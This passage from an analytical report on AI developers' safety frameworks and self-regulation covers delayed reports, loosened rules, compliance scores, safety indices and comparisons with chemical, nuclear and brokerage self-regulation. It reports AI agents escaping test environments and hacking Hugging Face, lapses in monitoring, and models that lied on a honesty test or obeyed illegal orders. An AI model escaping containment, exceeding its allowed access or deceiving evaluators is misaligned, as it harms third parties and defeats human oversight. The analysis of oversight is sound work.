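| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No separate system card |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
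| Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think | 12 February 2026 | No new risk evaluations published at release |

The companies often said that a release was of a kind that didn't need a report yet. Google called the first public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The Deep Think case is more serious. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". When the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked about new evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card, which led the group to suspect that Deep Think had been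 running on the new model.

A company can test a model thoroughly and be slow to write up the results, so a late report doesn't prove that the testing was late. But until the report appears, outsiders can't tell whether the testing was done on time, even though people are already using the model. The delays fit the race argument reasonably well, because publishing a report takes time that a company could spend on the launch. They also fit ordinary disorganisation, and the dates alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

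### Where companies became stricter

Since the February rewrite, Anthropic has given more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose its board. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, covering its most dangerous internal models as well as its public ones, and published a long *Risk Report* (2026) in August. It is also meeting some of its public goals early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons in October, almost three months ahead of schedule.

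OpenAI tightened its safeguards after an accident in July 2026, when its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger monitoring and security. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring requires about 20% additional computing power. A company that cared only about speed would be unlikely to accept this without strong pressure, but a break-in at another company creates such pressure.

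During the same weeks, OpenAI faced a test of the strictest part of its framework. Under the April 2025 version, if a model reached the "Critical" level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified the safeguards for that level. In August, it had early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach that level for cybersecurity, and it began rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level, and described the safeguards it would require. A company that writes its requirements this late can choose ones it already knows it can meet. This is close to the easy definition that Anthropic said it had rejected. But OpenAI did give its own model its most restrictive rating, which is the opposite of what Karnofsky feared would happen under pressure.

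The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

No published rule required the most expensive recent precaution, a training delay at Anthropic. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that no security incident had prompted the delay. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it to improve later models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also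 paused the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The simplest race model would not predict such a step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out Amodei's different theory of competition, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices persuaded them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and it applies best to practices that recruits can see.

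The delay also shows that, since dropping the pause, Anthropic stops when its leaders think it should. Under the old policy, outsiders could in principle have predicted when the company would stop. A competitor deciding whether to slow down too now has less to rely on.

### Small departures that become ordinary

Standards can also slip without anyone deciding to lower them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had found erosion in the rubber seals of the booster rockets after earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, NASA took this as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. Eventually the burden of proof shifted, and engineers who wanted to postpone a launch had to show that it was unsafe.

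Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to AI companies. They name four causes: pressure to deliver, treating past success as proof of safety, organisational divisions that keep warnings from decision-makers, and overseers who grow too close to the people they oversee. They contrast this process, which doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith, with the "amoral calculator", a manager who weighs the cost of breaking a rule and decides to break it.

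The race models in the previous section describe something much closer to that calculator, so the two accounts call for different evidence. The best evidence of competitive pressure is a decision that refers to rivals, comes soon after a rival's move, or is reversed when rivals slow down. The best evidence of normalization is a series of small exceptions, each justified by the harmless outcome of the one before. These would continue even if every rival slowed down, because staff would have stopped seeing them as exceptions. The accounts overlap, since competition is one source of the pressure to deliver.

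A possible example comes from Anthropic's first year under its policy, when it broke two of its own rules, saw no harm and then relaxed them. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, explaining that the short deadline had led to rushed work. It had also failed to design some tests around a required safety margin, and it replaced the exact margin with an informal estimate because nobody could yet calculate an exact one with confidence.

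That is the pattern Vaughan described, but a sensible company would do the same with a badly designed rule. Open disclosure doesn't show which explanation is right, because NASA's engineers had also documented the damaged seals openly.

xAI's exception came sooner. Its framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit didn't apply to a model for coding. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. One exception is too few to show a drift, and a deliberate choice to keep to the launch date would explain it equally well.

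Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that, because they chose three famous disasters, their cases show how normalization works but not how often it ends badly. Their evidence from AI companies comes from public sources, such as statements by departing researchers, whereas Vaughan could use the records of an official investigation. Without comparable records from an AI developer, the claim that normalization is under way at these companies is plausible but not established.

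### How to tell decay from learning

Companies that loosen a rule say they have learned something, which is sometimes true. The most useful test is whether the company's reason would still hold if it had no competitors. Anthropic's doubts about its safety margin pass this test, because a monopolist would find the margin just as hard to calculate. Its reason for dropping the pause fails, because it depends on the risk of falling behind competitors.

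On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating its new security standard, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people the standard had to stop. Anthropic argued that dangerous users were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal the model, and that few employees could steal it anyway. The argument is reasonable, but a company that drops a requirement about a week before it has to meet it should expect suspicion. The change would have been much more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier, or if an outside expert had publicly agreed with it.

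A company that is learning should also find that some of its rules were too weak. Developers have strengthened their rules on monitoring and reporting by adding new dangers to watch for, such as automated AI research and manipulation, and new reports to publish. But most of the written changes to the rules on what a company must do once it finds a danger have weakened them, by allowing more discretion and giving more weight to what rivals do. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra are the main exception. This pattern is roughly what the race argument predicts, because watching and reporting burden a company much less than stopping does.

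*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic's delay moves the start of training from November to January. Anthropic has said it will wait longer if necessary. If it published the security and alignment standard it is waiting to meet, outsiders could check in January whether it had met the standard or had simply run out of time.

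## How far companies have kept their promises

A company can leave its safety rules unchanged for years and still not follow them. Outsiders find this harder to detect than a change of wording, because companies publish their rules but not most of their conduct. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt so far to check compliance. It compares the promises of 2023 with what the companies had since published about their own practices.

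Sixteen companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, eight others that September, and Apple in July 2024. They all made the same eight promises: to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

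The July text covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market. Read literally, its promises did not apply to a new model on a par with GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. The September text closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

### How the 16 companies scored

Wang and colleagues split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The promise to protect weights, for example, became three indicators covering cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access. They then checked each company against each indicator, using only evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024 and ignoring leaks and press reports.

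Two team members scored all 480 combinations separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team then settled the rest. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the promises' vague wording. A company has plenty of room to judge in its own favour if two people with the same documents disagree about a quarter of the time on whether it kept its promises.

| Company | All 30 indicators | Three indicators on protecting weights |
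|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 67% |
| Google | 77% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 67% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% |
| Meta | 67% | 0% |
| IBM | 53% | 0% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% | 0% |
| Cohere | 43% | 0% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% | 0% |
| Apple | 13% | 0% |

The companies' average score was 53% overall and 17% for protecting model weights. Apple's score may be partly explained by timing, because it had only five months between signing the commitments and the cut-off date, while the other companies had at least fifteen.

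The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against about 40% for everyone else. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged less than 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the July signers' existing business better. If so, the agreement was shallow in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, since the companies with the best scores had the least to change.

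Some of the high scores were also easy to earn. Marking AI-generated content had the best average of the eight promises, 92%, largely because companies that make no sound or images passed automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. All 16 companies published what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta's work with two child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

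### What a zero means

A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without disclosing it. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, committed companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing any evidence.

Companies' silence is easiest to excuse on security, because a detailed description of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping thieves much. Some of the zero scores may also matter little, because several signatories mostly don't develop models and have few weights to guard.

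The same caution applies to good scores. A company can earn a point for limiting access to its model weights by describing such limits, but an employee with a copied password might still get past them. The scores therefore measure how much a company has publicly disclosed about keeping its promises. This information is incomplete, but the White House arranged to collect even less, setting up no way to monitor the commitments.

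Asking the companies directly produced similar findings. Wang and colleagues recount that *MIT Technology Review* questioned the first seven signatories after a year and got answers from six. The magazine found more progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research than on sharing information and rewarding outside reports.

The scores are now almost two years old, and some would be higher today. Meta, Nvidia and Cohere all scored zero for protecting weights, but by December 2025 METR found that each had a safety framework covering the subject. A written policy would probably earn them at least one of the three points. The larger change will come from the external auditors that the Accord requires. An auditor can inspect security measures that a company has good reason to hide from the public, and so could tell whether a company that discloses nothing has measures in place. Outsiders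 will learn this only if somebody publishes the auditor's findings.

### Promises too vague to break

Precise promises are easier to check, and the frontier safety frameworks were supposed to be more precise than the White House text. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, tested this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by grading the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

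The researchers also calculated that a company copying the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%.

| Part of the framework | Best commitments combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible, and who checks them | 75% | 20% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | 39% | 17% |

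The strongest commitments are therefore spread across companies. Even Anthropic could gain 20 points by making promises that at least one rival has already made. Adopting all of them might be harder than adopting any one, but the figures weaken the argument that companies have gone as far as anyone can.

The gap is widest for responsibility and checking, where developers could borrow practices from other industries without new science. Banks have long had senior executives in charge of risk, but only Anthropic among the twelve developers described such a post in detail. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. By contrast, all twelve scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would tolerate, mostly because they used words like "severe" without saying how they would measure severity.

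Most of the frameworks also leave the largest decisions open, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". A company that promises to consider pausing can keep that promise by discussing a pause and deciding against it. A low score in this evaluation therefore often means that a company promised little, and is not evidence that it broke a promise.

The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their rules.

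### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute tries to grade companies' conduct as well as their documents. The July 2026 edition of its index covers 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to 3 June. Each reviewer grades whole areas and decides how much weight to give each indicator. Using the American scale, where an A is worth 4, the institute averages the reviewers' grades for each area, then averages the six areas.

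| Company | Score | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Risk testing | Current harms | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | F | F |
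| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F | F | F |

In half a year, one company's grade rose and four fell. The institute had already called company practices "far short of emerging global standards" in December, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). Grades may have fallen partly because the July edition was the first to count safety incidents and military uses of AI. Companies scored lowest on existential safety, meaning plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and none got more than a D+ in that category.

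Companies can give their own account in the index's 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it this time. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer, and its grade fell from a D to an F. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer either.

A graded company has some fair complaints. The grades depend so much on disclosure that a careful but secretive developer will do badly. Another reviewer might weigh the indicators differently. Chinese companies work under state rules that leave them less reason to publish their own policies, so the institute now gives its reviewers a summary of those rules. A company could also argue that selling to an army is a political question rather than a safety failure.

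But the method has a bias in the companies' favour too. The institute has to assume that their official statements are true.

### The gap between minimum and leading practice in late 2026

The best and worst companies differ widely in all three areas the norms cover, but outsiders can measure the gap well in only one.

| Area | Strongest known practice | Weakest known practice | What outsiders can check |
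|---|---|---|---|
| Secure: protecting weights | Anthropic has a published security standard and has delayed training partly to improve security | Naver's framework does not cover the subject | Very little |
| Legal: refusing illegal orders | Two Claude models, o3 and GPT-5.2 refused in every test run | Nova 2 and GLM 4.7 obeyed in every run | A great deal, by running the model |
| Safe: testing before release | OpenAI tests for the widest range of dangers and uses outside testers | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai publish little that anyone could assess | Mostly what the company reports |

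**Secure.** The index doesn't grade how well companies protect their weights, because they rarely disclose enough, so the known gap is between one document and another. Anthropic was the only one of the 16 companies Wang and colleagues studied to report a programme against insider threats, yet it later dropped sophisticated insiders from its security standard. Its recent training delay suggests that even Anthropic, which has the best documentation, did not think its protection was good enough. For developers that publish their weights, such as DeepSeek, protecting them matters only until release.

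Companies have no shared norm on training data against which to compare them. Neither the set of 30 indicators nor the set of 37 covers whether a developer had the right to use the material it trained on. A high safety rank is a poor guide to how a developer obtained its data. Anthropic, which ranked first in the index, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

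In 2023 the companies promised to "advance" privacy. Wang and colleagues doubted that anyone could say what would count as enough. In practice, data-protection law sets the minimum standard, which differs from country to country.

The weakest practice on model behaviour may fall short of what the law already requires. The index's reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of children on a large scale, and that people had used it to undress others in photographs. If those reports are right, xAI failed to meet a standard that did not depend on companies agreeing to it. The leading companies have the most to explain about unauthorised access to computers, another crime with a long-settled definition.

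Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for testing the safety of their models. All three document how they draw out a model's full abilities, work with outside testers and pay people who report flaws. xAI published no results on whether its models could automate AI research.

The leading companies also have gaps in their safety testing. No company in the index ran controlled trials of how much its flagship model would help people do harm. Almost none let independent experts review their safety tests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of their outside testers.

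*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave when they work as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Researchers can run released models themselves, so this kind of evidence doesn't depend on what companies choose to publish.

They cannot do that with models still inside the company, where the minimum standard is hardest to find. OpenAI was the only company to tell the index how its outside testing relates to internal use. It said the testing finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff. A model can do damage in that period, as OpenAI's did in July. Anthropic's risk reports on its internal models are the most demanding known practice.

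Researchers and employees are worried about models that companies have not released. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written papers with senior OpenAI and Anthropic researchers, as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed." *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. A decision to withhold a model from customers can be a sign that testing works, but the company may still let its own staff and systems use the model.

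### Models that reached outside systems during tests

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that it had detected an automated attack on its systems. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company went to the police before it knew who was responsible. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI said that its own models had carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The immediate damage was limited, but Booth points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

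Anthropic had also begun to disclose four cases of its own by 4 August, when Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) published *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, and Meta reported an incident that week. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the incidents at the three companies involved the same testing contractor. Hiring an outside specialist is usually good practice, but when rivals all hire the same one, a single weakness can affect them all.

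When the incidents happened, these companies were testing their models for hacking ability, as they had promised to do in the 2023 commitments. Of the 16 signatories, only OpenAI and Anthropic did red-teaming that covered every danger on the White House list. Both had unusually capable models to test, and testing less would not have made either company safer. But none of the 30 indicators measures how securely a company runs its tests, so a developer could have received full marks for red-teaming and still have lost control of a model during a test.

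After OpenAI published a technical report on the breach, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. The signs had begun weeks before the breach. Sabin's account includes some escapes that staff saw and let pass, which look like the normalization of deviance, and some that nobody noticed, which fit that description less well.

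Even earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes this account from a *New York Times* investigation published on the day the companies signed the Accord. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

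The newspaper saw the messages, so the warning is well supported. The claim that nothing followed rests on the two employees, whom the newspaper did not name, and Marcus is a long-standing critic of OpenAI. Even so, this is unusually direct evidence of the mechanism that race models describe, because the executives gave the release date as their reason. They did not mention a rival in the published account, but a release date matters mainly because a competitor might release first.

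The incidents also offer some evidence for self-policing. OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers and published an account of its mistakes. Anthropic and Meta came forward within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, which looks like the start of a disclosure norm. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that AI developers and security firms were rethinking how they test advanced models. Ranking companies only by the number of incidents they report would penalise this candour, because a company that reports none may have had none or may never have looked.

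It is also unclear what share of incidents the public cases represent. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). Many of these may be trivial. The companies decide which ones to disclose, unless a victim such as Hugging Face discloses one first.

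OpenAI's process failed between the warning and the decision. The two employees reached the top executives and got an answer, but they had no way to delay the tests. According to the index, only two of the nine companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have published a whistleblowing policy, but even the best policies scored at or near zero on how the company must investigate a report. The index's reviewers, working from evidence gathered before the breach, had advised OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the company's internal safety group.

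## What self-regulation achieved in chemicals, nuclear power and other industries

Chemical makers, nuclear operators and stockbrokers began policing themselves decades before AI developers did, so researchers have had time to measure some of the results. The chemical industry's record is the best documented because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987.

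### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched the Responsible Care programme and required all its members to adopt it.

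The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. These covered how companies organised their work and set no targets for results. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for instance, but the code did not specify by how much. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed themselves once a year, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

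King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. A plant's score was the gap between that estimate and its actual emissions. The data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants.

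Members improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler analysis they improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than two. This may be because the programme turned the attention of campaigners and regulators towards the companies outside it.

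The study is limited because toxic emissions are only one of the things the codes covered, and members may have reported theirs more fully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in this period. Lenox attributed the long-term improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The trade association replied that it had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification.

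### Why weak performers join

King and Lenox also found that firms that polluted more than usual for their size and type of business were more likely to be members. Economists call this adverse selection. If a programme has no way to separate good applicants from bad ones, it attracts the bad ones, because they have the most to gain from its reputation.

Suppose membership costs a company 1 in fees and paperwork. The label is worth 4 to a dirty company because it makes lawsuits and inspections less likely. A clean company has less to fear from these, so the label is worth only 0.5 to it. If nobody checks members, the dirty company gains 3 by joining, while the clean one would lose 0.5 and stays out. Now suppose the programme expels members that do not clean up, and cleaning up would cost the dirty company 5. It would lose 2 by joining, so it stays out. Customers can now take the label as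 a sign that a company is clean, which might raise its value to the clean company to 2, enough for that company to join.

Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes in 2003, using data on more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox's summary in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003), dirtier firms tended to join at least one programme and cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection of dirtier firms had expelled members that broke the rules, and the less successful ones had not. Lenox offers expulsion only as a speculative explanation, and four programmes are too few to prove that it made the difference.

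Expulsion is rare because trade associations depend on their members' fees. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes an exception. In 1995, the National Association of Chemical Distributors ended the memberships of three companies that refused to have their policies checked, and it ended nine more after introducing compulsory inspections in 1998. Its members had a commercial reason to accept this enforcement, because the chemical manufacturers that supplied them already insisted on inspections of their own.

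The US ski industry launched a voluntary environmental charter called Sustainable Slopes in 2000, and 177 resorts joined. In 2004, the public policy scholars Jorge Rivera and Peter de Leon compared members with other ski areas. High Country News' *Ski areas green image not backed by action* reports that members were more likely to score poorly on an environmental scorecard, and that the charter had no outside oversight, specific standards or sanctions. According to Grist's *New Report Blasts Ski Industry’s Voluntary Environmental Program*, Rivera and de Leon also criticised two government agencies for supporting the charter and so giving it credibility it had not earned.

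The resorts objected that the scores, which came from an environmental group's report cards for 2001 and 2002, left out many of the steps resorts take. SAM Magazine's *Academics areas differ on Sustainable Slopes* (2004) records the researchers' reply that no other third-party information existed. The objection is fair and makes this study weaker evidence than the work on chemicals, since a campaign group may, for example, mark a resort down heavily for expanding. But if the resorts most at odds with conservationists were also the most eager to join, that would still be adverse selection.

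The Accord could attract weak performers too, since it offers a White House signing ceremony and has no penalties. But its membership shows no clear pattern, since Anthropic and xAI both signed it and are near opposite ends of the AI Safety Index.

### Fewer accidents but no less pollution

Later studies of Responsible Care covered more years and accounted more carefully for companies choosing whether to join. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. This finding is harsher than King and Lenox's because it suggests that joining made companies pollute more.

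The same two economists reached the opposite conclusion about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents by about three a year per 100 plants, or 69%. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

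A plausible reason for the difference is that accidents cost chemical companies much more than routine pollution does. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, can kill its staff, and also costs other companies money. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) measured how the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations moved after 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident cut the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. The loss was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care, and negligible after the launch.

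Responsible Care therefore met its founders' main need, which was to stop one company's accident from hurting the rest. Barnett and King think it did so largely through openness, since members gave thousands of plant tours and helped one another respond to emergencies. Investors became calmer about accidents at member firms in particular, and free riders outside the programme benefited from this as much as members did.

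If AI developers behave like companies in these industries, their joint standards will do most to prevent the incidents that make headlines, such as break-ins at other companies. Harms that, like routine pollution, nobody can trace to one developer would get less attention.

### What outside audits added

In 2005 Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory, which let researchers compare the same plants before and after the change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) looked at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

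These results are discouraging for the Accord, whose main addition to earlier pledges is an external auditor. Nash's account of an earlier, optional check suggests why certification may have changed so little. For example, the verifiers confirmed that a company had a written plan for transport accidents but did not judge whether the plan would work. The Accord's auditors will likewise check whether a company's controls operate as the company intends. But the chemical companies had already run their programme for 15 years when certification began. Some AI developers are starting from much less, so audits may change more at those companies.

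The international environmental standard ISO 14001 has a better record. To earn the certificate, a plant must set up a system for managing its environmental effects, which an outside auditor usually checks. The standard sets no limits on pollution, and its monitoring and sanctions are weak. Even so, *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), a study of over 3,000 US facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than the others. A companion study of nearly 3,700 facilities (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that certification also improved compliance with the law.

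Both studies accounted for each facility's past record and its choice to seek certification, so their results are less likely to reflect only that better plants joined more often. Other researchers have found mixed results, so the finding is not settled. If it holds, auditing management systems can improve conduct in some settings. Part of the reason may be that managers sought the ISO certificate plant by plant and could lose it, whereas the chemical association imposed certification on companies that were already members.

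### The nuclear industry's institute

The strongest example of successful self-regulation is in nuclear power. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran US nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise standards at all of them.

Its founding chairman later explained the reasoning in a line that Barnett and King quote: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of the institute, argues that an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. An operator could not protect itself just by being careful, so it had a selfish reason to help the worst operator improve and to treat it harshly if it refused. The fear was realistic, since US regulators approved no new nuclear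 plant for decades after Three Mile Island.

The institute sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know what a badly run control room looks like. The team watches people at work, interviews them and reviews maintenance records. The institute then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

The ratings are not public, but at an annual meeting the institute's president has shown the industry's chief executives how every company's plants scored. An executive whose plants rate poorly has to face peers who understand the rating and whose own businesses those plants endanger.

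Poor ratings also cost operators money, because their insurer takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. The operators insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they own together. It requires them to belong to the institute, which makes membership close to compulsory, since an operator that left would lose this insurance.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can fine an operator or close its plant, backs up the self-regulation run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that the institute has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

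Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much the commission mattered. The institute criticised the plant's management for years while it was running and earning money, with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then wrote a severe letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

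US reactors have become much more reliable since the institute's founding. They produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and almost 90% in 2000, and none has since had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island. Researchers cannot easily tell how much of this the institute achieved, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the commission tightened its own rules in the same years. Inspections also missed damage at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where leaking acid had eaten through nearly all the steel at one point in the reactor lid by 2002.

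### FINRA and the force of law

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. It has more than 3,000 member firms, far too many for their chief executives to shame one another in a meeting, so it relies on legal powers instead.

Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA. A brokerage that FINRA expels generally has to stop serving the public, whereas a chemical company that left its trade association could keep making chemicals. FINRA can also demand documents, inspect firms, fine them and ban individual brokers from the industry. It publishes its disciplinary decisions, so customers can look up a broker's record before handing over money.

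The law also limits FINRA's independence. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, has to approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC can review the decision. The term "self-regulation" therefore overstates FINRA's independence, since it is more like a branch of the regulator that the industry pays for and helps to run.

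Even with these powers, FINRA and its predecessor failed to discover Bernard Madoff's fraud in years of examining his brokerage, although he ran the fraud through an advisory business largely outside their authority. Three AI developers plan a standards authority patterned on FINRA, but without a similar law behind it, a company could leave and keep selling its models.

### Five conditions, tested on AI developers

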